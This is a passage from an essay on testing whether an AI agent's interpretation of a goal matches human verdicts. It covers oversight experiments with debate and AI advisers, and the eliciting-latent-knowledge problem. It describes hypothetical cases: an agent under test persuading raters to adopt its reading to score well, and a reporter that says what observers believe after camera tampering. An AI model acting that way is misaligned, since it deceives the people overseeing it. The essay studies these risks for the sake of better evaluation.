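More time helps raters who have missed a fact they could find, and it may let them notice that they have answered an easier question than the one asked. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people had five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They got 48.6% right, and combining the answers of four people raised this only to 50.0%. In earlier work, people with no time limit had reached an estimated 93.5%.

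But the answers to those questions were in the story. Raters who spend another hour on Anna's description have nothing new to read, and philosophers still show order effects after years of reflection.

Discussion can spread a fact that only one rater knows. It can also expose a swapped question, if someone points out that "Does she sound like Anna?" isn't what the evaluator asked. But the evidence that discussion improves verdicts is weak. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged statements about unfamiliar technologies after reading a debate between two AI models. Some then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. They had just read the arguments on both sides, so discussion may have had little left to add.

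Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. A panel of people recruited from one place could have a similar problem to the identical models, though people may not behave like copies of a model.

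Experts mainly supply facts. A neuroscientist might know whether the scan captured enough of Anna's brain to preserve her memories, and an engineer could explain what her program does at night, but neither has had any feedback on whether scanned people are alive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar problem in schemes that supervise AI by splitting a hard question into easier ones. These schemes assume that one person can judge every part correctly, but experts may disagree about some parts.

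Anna's case raises at least two questions: whether the program preserves her memories and character, and whether that is enough for her to be alive. Experts can help with the first, but the brain and information readings differ on the second. Separating the questions still helps the evaluator see which one the raters disagree about.

### Assistants and debates

An AI assistant can find facts, explain them in familiar terms and answer a rater's questions. Several experiments have measured how much this improves people's judgment.

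Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model that often made mistakes. They tested this arrangement on the timed stories and on specialised exam questions. Each result counts four people's answers and leaves out one person per task who did far better than the others without help. The model alone scored at most 66.9% on the stories and 65.6% on the exams.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) asked people questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Two AI debaters who had the text argued for opposite answers, using quotations that a program had checked. In a second version, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues also compared debate with a single adviser, but without a hidden text. They recruited people so that about half began with a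 false belief about the topic, which explains the low starting scores.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied statements that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of them correctly, and was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help.

| Experiment | Help | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | chat with a model | 57.2% | 75.4% |
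| Bowman and colleagues, timed stories | chat with a model | 48.6% | 76.8% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | one adviser | 60% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | debate | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, technologies | one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, technologies | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain statements | search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% |
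| Jain and colleagues, uncertain statements | two opposing AI cases | 69.3% | no gain |

The studies in the first four rows used models that are now old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Khan and colleagues' large gain also depended on the debaters having a text that the judges lacked. According to Carro and colleagues, another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others, found that debate did not consistently beat answering directly when debaters had no such extra information. Jain and colleagues suspect that their raters ignored the opposing cases, which contained twice as much text as any other form of help.

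A single adviser is risky because nobody points out what it has left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in an earlier experiment happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

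Raters' accuracy also depends on what the assistant shows them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on statements the fact-checker had judged correctly, and didn't significantly change accuracy on the others. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and conclusions, accuracy reached 86% where the assistant was right, but fell below the unaided level where it was wrong. Once raters had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and seeing the assistant's conclusions and confidence made raters less accurate overall.

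For Anna, this suggests an assistant that retrieves records of what her program does, without saying whether she is alive. The assistant would still have to choose which records to show, so the description step remains.

Even a good assistant may not help raters when the features behind a concept no longer occur together. Bowman and colleagues' participants found the model more useful for facts than for interpretation. On questions such as what a story's message was, its answers were more often made up or based on weak evidence. Whether a program with Anna's memories is Anna seems closer to a question of interpretation than to one of fact.

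### Teaching raters new concepts

Sometimes raters may lack a concept as well as a fact. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) gave the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that grows slowly and is never romantic. Explaining it properly to an outsider means teaching them a good deal about Korean culture. Kim argued that people will similarly have to expand their concepts to share values with machines.

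Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They eliminated 97.6% of these patterns because examples of them could not teach a weaker version of AlphaZero. They then removed patterns that human games explained as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

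Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51, improving on eight of the 13 concepts and doing worse on two. The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Still, the final puzzles were new, so the players hadn't just memorised solutions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that most studies of AI assistance measure judgment only while the help is available,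 which doesn't show whether people will judge new claims better later.

Another approach is to name machine concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar words encourage people to assume that a machine's concept matches their own. In one experiment, they had a language model score its own answers, then added a new word to its vocabulary. They trained only that word's internal representation, using the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word came to stand for what the model counted as good. Asking for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense produced effusive writing, and asking for the opposite produced a refusal.

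An evaluator could use the same precaution with Anna. If the agent's world model has a category that includes most living people, calling that category "alive" would suggest an answer before any rater had judged her, so the evaluator could give it a made-up name instead.

Hewitt and colleagues warn that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A model's own explanation may not help them understand it either. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a model learned a new word for one-sentence answers and then offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a second model also gave much shorter replies. Both models seemed to treat "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning people would be unlikely to guess.

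Suppose the agent distinguishes two kinds of pause in Anna's program. The program resumes exactly where it stopped after one kind, and rebuilds her state from a summary after the other. An evaluator could name the two kinds, teach them to raters through examples, and check that the raters can sort new pauses correctly. This training would help raters who couldn't previously tell the cases apart, but it wouldn't settle whether either kind of pause is a death, just as the term "gestational mother" doesn't settle who the mother is.

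### Why nobody can mark the verdicts

In all these experiments, someone could check the answers. Bowman and colleagues call their design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants work without the experts, who check the results at the end. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used an answer key in place of the experts. Khan and colleagues could check answers against the stories. Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters by comparing their moves with AlphaZero's. Chess also allows another check, because a player who has learned something useful should win more games.

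Sandwiching needs a group of experts to check the raters' assisted verdicts, and there is no such group for Anna's case. On the reporting view, a right answer may exist, but nobody knows it. On the settling view, the raters' verdicts create the answer, so there is no separate answer to check them against. On the forecasting view, the evaluator could compare an assisted verdict with what the same rater says after long reflection. But if the assistant also guides that reflection, the two verdicts may agree because the assistant influenced both. Jain and colleagues note that there may already be no good way to get reference answers to moral questions.

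The evaluator can still test an assistant on questions that do have answers, such as whether a scan has lost someone's memories. The evaluator should discard help that makes raters worse at answering these questions. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an assistant can be accurate about memory and still favour one interpretation of death.

The same limit applies to confidence. Carro and colleagues found that after a debate, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all participants. They could calculate this only because they knew the answers, and nobody can run the same calculation on confident verdicts about Anna.

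### When the assistant supplies the answer

The main objection to assisted judgment is that the assistant has to interpret Anna's case, as anyone describing it would. If raters adopt that interpretation, their verdicts reflect the assistant's translation of the goal, and the agreement score compares one machine's reading with another's. In the worst case, the assistant is the agent under test, which could get a high score by persuading raters to accept its reading.

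Ordinary rating work provides some evidence that this can happen. *EduPanel* (2026) tests an AI judge of teaching videos with 12 experts, who scored videos before and after seeing the AI's scores and explanations. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement described earlier, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The experts' average error fell by 0.14 points against the study's main reference scores, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 against reference scores that people had produced without AI. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from experts moving towards the AI's scores. No group rescored the videos without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the change the AI caused.

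An evaluator can test for this influence by using two assistants that favour rival readings. The check has five steps:

1. Divide the raters at random into three groups and give everyone the same description of Anna.
2. Give one group an assistant instructed to make the best honest case for the information reading, and another group an assistant that does the same for the brain reading. The third group gets no assistant.
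3. Use the same AI model for both assistants, so that one isn't simply better at persuading people.
4. Ask a few factual questions afterwards to see whether the raters took in what the assistants told them.
5. Compare the groups' verdicts.

If 70% of the first group call Anna alive and only 30% of the second do, the help determined the answer. Combining the groups would hide this, because the even split would look like ordinary disagreement. If both groups end near 70%, the verdict is at least stable under this kind of pressure.

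The formula used earlier for framing effects gives the share of people whose answer would depend on which assistant they had:

| "Alive" with the information reading's assistant | "Alive" with the brain reading's assistant | People who would change their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 40% to 100% |
| 85% | 55% | 30% to 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 0% to 60% |

In the second row, the majority verdict stays the same, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the assistant. Even in the third row, many individuals could change their minds in opposite directions. Asking everyone for a verdict both before and after the help would reveal some of these changes, although people may then stick to their first answer.

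The groups also need to be large enough. If each has 100 raters and about 70% give the same answer, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points between the groups. With 400 raters in each, this falls to about 6.

Khan and colleagues' single-adviser experiment resembles this check, because they ran it once with an adviser arguing for the right answer and once with an adviser arguing for the wrong one. Judges were right 78% of the time on average. Even if they were always right with the first adviser, they must have been right at least 56% of the time with the second, so they did not simply adopt the adviser's answer. Carro and colleagues' average of 48.8% is harder to interpret, because judges would score about 50% whether they always followed the adviser or ignored it and guessed. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of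 adviser.

### What a stable verdict leaves open

A verdict can hold up with both assistants and still be wrong. Both assistants may rely on the same incomplete records, and both groups may share a bias that neither assistant challenges, such as a strong reaction to Anna's voice. If neither the brain reading nor the information reading is right, two assistants who argue only for those readings may never raise the better alternative.

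A verdict can be unstable even when the question has an answer, because a skilled assistant might talk raters out of a correct judgment. This may become more common as assistants improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four games, which found that debate was the most successful method of supervision at a given gap in skill, but that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Comparing each assisted group with the unassisted one shows how far each assistant moved opinion, but not whether the assistant that moved it further had the better case or the more effective rhetoric.

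Teaching raters the agent's concepts causes a different problem. If they begin to judge deaths more as the agent does, the evaluator can't treat this as progress, because the test is supposed to find out whether the agent has the right goal. Schut and colleagues counted a lesson as successful when a grandmaster's moves became more like AlphaZero's. That makes sense in chess, where the grandmaster and AlphaZero share a goal and AlphaZero is better at reaching it.

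The raters' values may also have changed. The people who gave the agent the goal "prevent deaths" had never heard of the two kinds of pause. Someone who has spent months studying them may come to care about unbroken computation and stop caring about bodies. On the forecasting view, the new verdict is better evidence if it comes from understanding Anna's situation, but not if the lessons have replaced the values the goal was supposed to express. The rater may not be able to tell which has happened.

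As a precaution, we can keep a second panel that hasn't had the lessons. When the two panels disagree, the taught raters can explain their reasons in ordinary words. This should often be possible, since Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length. Suppose a taught rater says that the second kind of pause is a death because the summary leaves out most of Anna's memories. If the untaught raters then agree, the lesson probably revealed a fact that already mattered to them. If they understand the explanation and still see no reason to call it a death, the taught raters' judgments may no longer reflect those of the people who set the goal.

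## What high and low agreement show

An evaluator who has chosen the cases, described them and collected the verdicts still has to interpret the scores. Much depends on whether the raters agreed with one another. A candidate reading can score high or low on both clear and contested cases:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreement on clear cases | the reading as it stands, unless the raters share a mistake | whether a small repair would save the reading |
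| High agreement on clear cases | gross errors about cases that people find easy | which of the surviving readings is right |
| High agreement on contested cases | that the reading usually sides with the minority | whether the majority is right, and why the reading matches it |
| Low agreement on contested cases | that the reading usually sides with the majority | whether the majority is right, or the cases have answers at all |

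A verdict on a clear case is much stronger evidence than one on a contested case. Suppose two readings give opposite answers and the majority is right. If 95% of raters agree, a randomly chosen verdict favours the reading it matches by 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05). If only 55% agree, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 (0.55 to 0.45). These odds multiply across cases, so a reading needs about 15 more matches than misses on contested cases to offset one miss on a clear case.

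A match with human judgments on a clear case counts for less, because the remaining rival readings usually match too. The brain and information readings, for example, both match on the surgical patient.

Before dropping a reading that fails on clear cases, the evaluator should check that the raters understood the description and didn't share a false belief. Putnam's observers of 1750 would have shared one. The designers might also repair the reading. If they added "irreversibly" to the heart reading, the surgical patient would count as alive. That may be the right correction, but the revised reading needs to be tested on new verdicts because the designers used the existing ones to revise it.

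On contested cases, the agreement ceiling limits how often a reading can be expected to match human verdicts. If the ceiling is 55%, a reading that matched 80 out of 100 verdicts would be about five standard deviations above it, most likely because the system or its designers had seen the answers.

Low agreement between a reading and the raters on contested cases is only weak evidence against the reading. The scan's voice may have swayed most of the raters, in which case the minority who agree with the reading may be right. Low agreement is still a practical warning, because an agent that acted on the reading would often overrule most people.

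### A reading that predicts the raters

Even a very high score may mean only that the system is predicting the raters' judgments, like the agent that learned to predict an engineer's labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI has a predictor, which forecasts what a camera in the vault will show, and a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

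Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator takes the predictor's picture of what is happening in the vault and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake image of it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The argument that people's labels can't favour the direct translator goes as follows:

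1. People watch videos and label each one according to whether they think the diamond is still there.
2. When a label is right, both reporters match it.
3. When a trick has fooled the people, the label is wrong. The human simulator matches it and the direct translator doesn't.
4. The human simulator therefore never scores lower than the direct translator, and it scores higher if even one label is wrong.
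5. More labels from the same people can add ties or widen the simulator's lead, but can't reverse it.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 cases for the goal "prevent deaths" consistently but get 30 wrong. A reading that carries over the intended goal perfectly scores 0.97, while a system that perfectly predicts the raters' answers scores 1.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two formal versions of this. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator, although this result does not rule out an honest agent. Both proofs assume that the agent and its developers describe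 the world with the same variables, so they do not cover the change of world model that makes a transfer necessary.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) says that one wrong label is enough to rule out "tell the truth" and leave "say what the questioner believes". This holds for a learner that must fit every label, but real training tolerates some misfit. Christiano and colleagues think that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. They also suggest finding the few labels that most influence which reporter emerges, then checking those more carefully or discarding them. Similarly, an evaluator could train a model simply to predict the raters' judgments, then re-examine every case where it disagrees with the leading reading. If the two never disagree, they will get the same score.

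The argument matters most for readings that a machine has learned. The brain reading is a written rule that doesn't mention raters, so anyone can see that it isn't a prediction of their answers. But when a neural network is trained to carry over "prevent deaths", people may be able to see only its answers.

### When the truth comes out later

A case can separate the two reporters if people judge it wrongly and someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the label. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator uses one of them. The observers check a few others, find nothing and conclude that the diamond is safe. The operator labels it unsafe, so a reporter that simulates the observers gets the case wrong.

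But training on the operator's labels might produce a better simulator. A simulator that reasons like a person who has checked all 100 flaws would find the ninth flaw and match the operator. It would fail only when a trick depends on something no person understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors, and no operator could set up that trick on purpose. Revealed answers can therefore stop a system from imitating careless people, but the system may learn to imitate careful people.

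An evaluator can run a similar test with some facts about scanned people. Suppose the evaluator has records of 40 people's scans, which show that 20 of the people have lost nearly all their memories. The raters see only short conversations in which all 40 sound normal, and they call everyone alive. A system that predicts these verdicts matches all 40, while the information reading matches 20. After the evaluator shows them the records, the raters decide that the 20 people who lost their memories are dead. The information reading now matches all 40 verdicts, and the system's original answers match only 20. But a system that had predicted what raters would say after seeing the records would also match all 40.

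Sometimes no such case exists. The Alignment Research Center, which published the work on the diamond, later offered prizes for solutions to the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entries to handle tampering that no later action would reveal. For example, someone might disconnect the vault's camera and controls from the world and attach them to a simulation that would show the owners what they expected, whatever they did next.

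In other cases, there may be no hidden fact to discover. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers. They note that swapping the diamond for a fake is plainly theft, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not a central example of theft. Anna's case looks more like the slow replacement, so later discoveries may not settle it.

ARC suspects that better data alone can't solve the problem, and that training will probably have to depend on a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour. An evaluator who can't look inside the system can still ask it for reasons, although its answers are weaker evidence.

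### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reasons with those of language models. Three people from a pool of five judged each of 500 short moral scenarios from an existing dataset. Three models that have since been replaced by newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict 88.3% to 88.9% of the time. The people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time.

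For three of the five types of scenario, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. In one scenario, someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver says no, because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across the scenarios about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9%, whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

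| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind verdicts on excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Classification of an excuse (share who agree) | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Reason for a verdict about fairness (share who agree) | 0.727 | 0.648 |

Overlap is the number of principles that both parties chose, divided by the number that either chose. People overlapped with each other by only 0.265, so the figure of 0.235 is less alarming than it looks. The last column also pools the leading models with smaller ones, so it doesn't show how far the leading models alone differ from people. The consistent shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators share a broadly Central European background, and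 that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

The study supports its main claim that matching verdicts don't establish matching reasons. It gives less support to the idea that people share one set of reasons that a reading could match.

Raters' reasons are most useful to an evaluator for suggesting new cases. Suppose the driver says instead, "No, because I washed this car yesterday." Someone who rejects irrelevant excuses would reject this one, but someone who objects only to wrongdoing might let it pass. One rater may call the surgical patient alive because her brain still works, and another because her memories are intact. Their reasons imply different verdicts on Anna, and the evaluator can check whether the raters give those verdicts.

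### When the human standard is at fault

Low agreement can also come from a poor human standard. MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, scores a model's analysis against a checklist that philosophers wrote for each dilemma. Strong models had scored only about 60–75%. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the checklists themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models' checklists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had included, while the same models' free-form answers scored only 68.2% to 71.9%.

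Zhu and Lazar then used AI models to check the items against the benchmark's own rule that each item should reflect what most good answers would include. They found that 5,043 of the 11,450 items (44%) needed rewriting to meet this rule. The rewritten checklists raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that the wording of the checklists lowered the original scores. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well about morality, since making a criterion more general usually raises scores whether or not the original was unfair. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models scored. After the rewrite, a small model with 4 billion parameters scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new checklists barely distinguish the two. An even smaller model's checklists had covered 81.2% of the philosophers' content.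 If a checklist written for a different dilemma did nearly as well, high scores would mostly reflect generic advice.

An evaluator who finds that a reading scores badly may similarly discover that the verdicts were flawed. Zhu and Lazar sensibly applied their rule to every item, not only to those the models had failed. If an evaluator re-examines only the verdicts that a favoured reading failed to match, that reading's score will tend to rise even if the reading is wrong.

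Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, criticize human raters more strongly. They used over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts that nearly 700 people had labelled for moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. They estimate that people missed 52.7% of the moral content on average, while three language models missed 19.4%. However, people raised fewer false alarms, at 10.1% compared with 16.1% for the models.

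These texts had no answer key, so Skorski and Landowska inferred the right labels from the annotations themselves, using a statistical model that also estimates each annotator's reliability. The language model was included as another annotator. The method makes the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong, and also assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. If some annotators have a stricter idea of what counts as expressing "care", the method can record the difference as missed content.

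An independent expert also checked some posts in which the AI had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the AI in most cases. In one post, the writer asks whether the French president should get rid of an Algerian dictator, and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010–2012. No annotator had marked any moral content, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. The post clearly challenges authority, but whether it expresses care depends on how much the reader infers. A sample chosen this way also can't reveal moral content that the AI missed.

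I think this study is a reason to suspect that raters overlook things, but not a measurement of how often they do. An evaluator can test for this as they would for ignorance about brain death, by pointing out what raters seem to have missed, without saying which answer it supports, and asking again.

### How held-out verdicts stop being held out

A held-out verdict can accidentally stop being held out if extra training data makes the test cases familiar. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, discusses a classifier that saw wolves only in snowy photographs and learned to call anything on a light background a wolf. Telling wolves from huskies should then test whether a method can find the right concept despite misleading examples. Armstrong points out that a model trained on enough pictures of wolves, dogs, tanks and forests could probably pass both this test and the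 tank test without that ability.

This can happen even if the model hasn't seen the exact test pictures. Anna's case could become familiar if people published thousands of articles about scanned minds. A system trained on those articles might match raters' verdicts on Anna very well, which would be useful in her case. But its score would no longer indicate how it would extend the goal to something nobody had discussed.

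Direct leaks can also give a weak reading a respectable average score. Suppose a system has seen the verdicts on 30 of 100 cases and matches all of them, but matches only 60% of the others. Its overall score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The evaluator can reveal the gap by separately scoring cases that were written after the system's training data ended and kept private. Armstrong adds that, besides designing the benchmark well, evaluators must control what information and methods the algorithm can use.

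Even a private set of cases wears out if evaluators compare many methods on it and report the best. Suppose 20 methods each guess independently on 50 cases with two possible answers. Each expects to get 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. The chance that a particular method gets at least 32 right is only 3.2%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

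1 − (1 − 0.032)²⁰ ≈ 0.48

The expected number right for the best method is the sum of such chances over every possible threshold:

E(best) = P(best ≥ 1) + P(best ≥ 2) + … + P(best ≥ 50) ≈ 31.6

The best of the 20 is therefore expected to score about 63%, although none of them knows anything about the cases. More methods make this worse, and more cases make it better:

| Methods compared | Expected best score, 50 cases | Expected best score, 500 cases |
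|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

The remedy is to choose the winning guesser on one set of cases and score it on another. Its expected score then falls back to 50%.

An evaluator with a single reading can run into the same problem. Four wordings of each case and five scoring rules give 20 ways to score that reading, and reporting only the highest score again selects partly for luck. The 20 scores would resemble one another, so the inflation would be smaller than in the table, but readers can't allow for it unless they know how many combinations the evaluator tried.

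### What a report of the score should disclose

A single percentage reveals almost none of this. A trustworthy report of an agreement score should disclose:

- the original goal, every reading or method that the evaluator tried, including those dropped along the way, and any repairs made after seeing verdicts
- whether the evaluator treats verdicts as reports of the goal's meaning, as decisions or as forecasts
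- where the cases came from, whether the evaluator drew them at random or picked them by hand, and how many separate each pair of readings
- who wrote the descriptions, what they knew about the readings, and how much the verdicts changed with the wording
- who the raters were, how many judged each case, exactly what question they answered, and whether they could choose "undecided"
- what help the raters received, and what they said without it
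- separate scores for clear and contested cases, with the number of verdicts, the margin of error and the agreement ceiling for each
- the score of a system that simply predicts the raters, and the cases on which it differs from the winning reading
- the results on any cases whose truth came out later, or a statement that there were none
- the reasons that raters gave, and any verdicts that the evaluator corrected or discarded, with the rule for doing so
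- when the cases were written, who has seen them, and when the system's training data ended
- how many times anyone has used the same cases to compare methods, and how the winner scored on a fresh set
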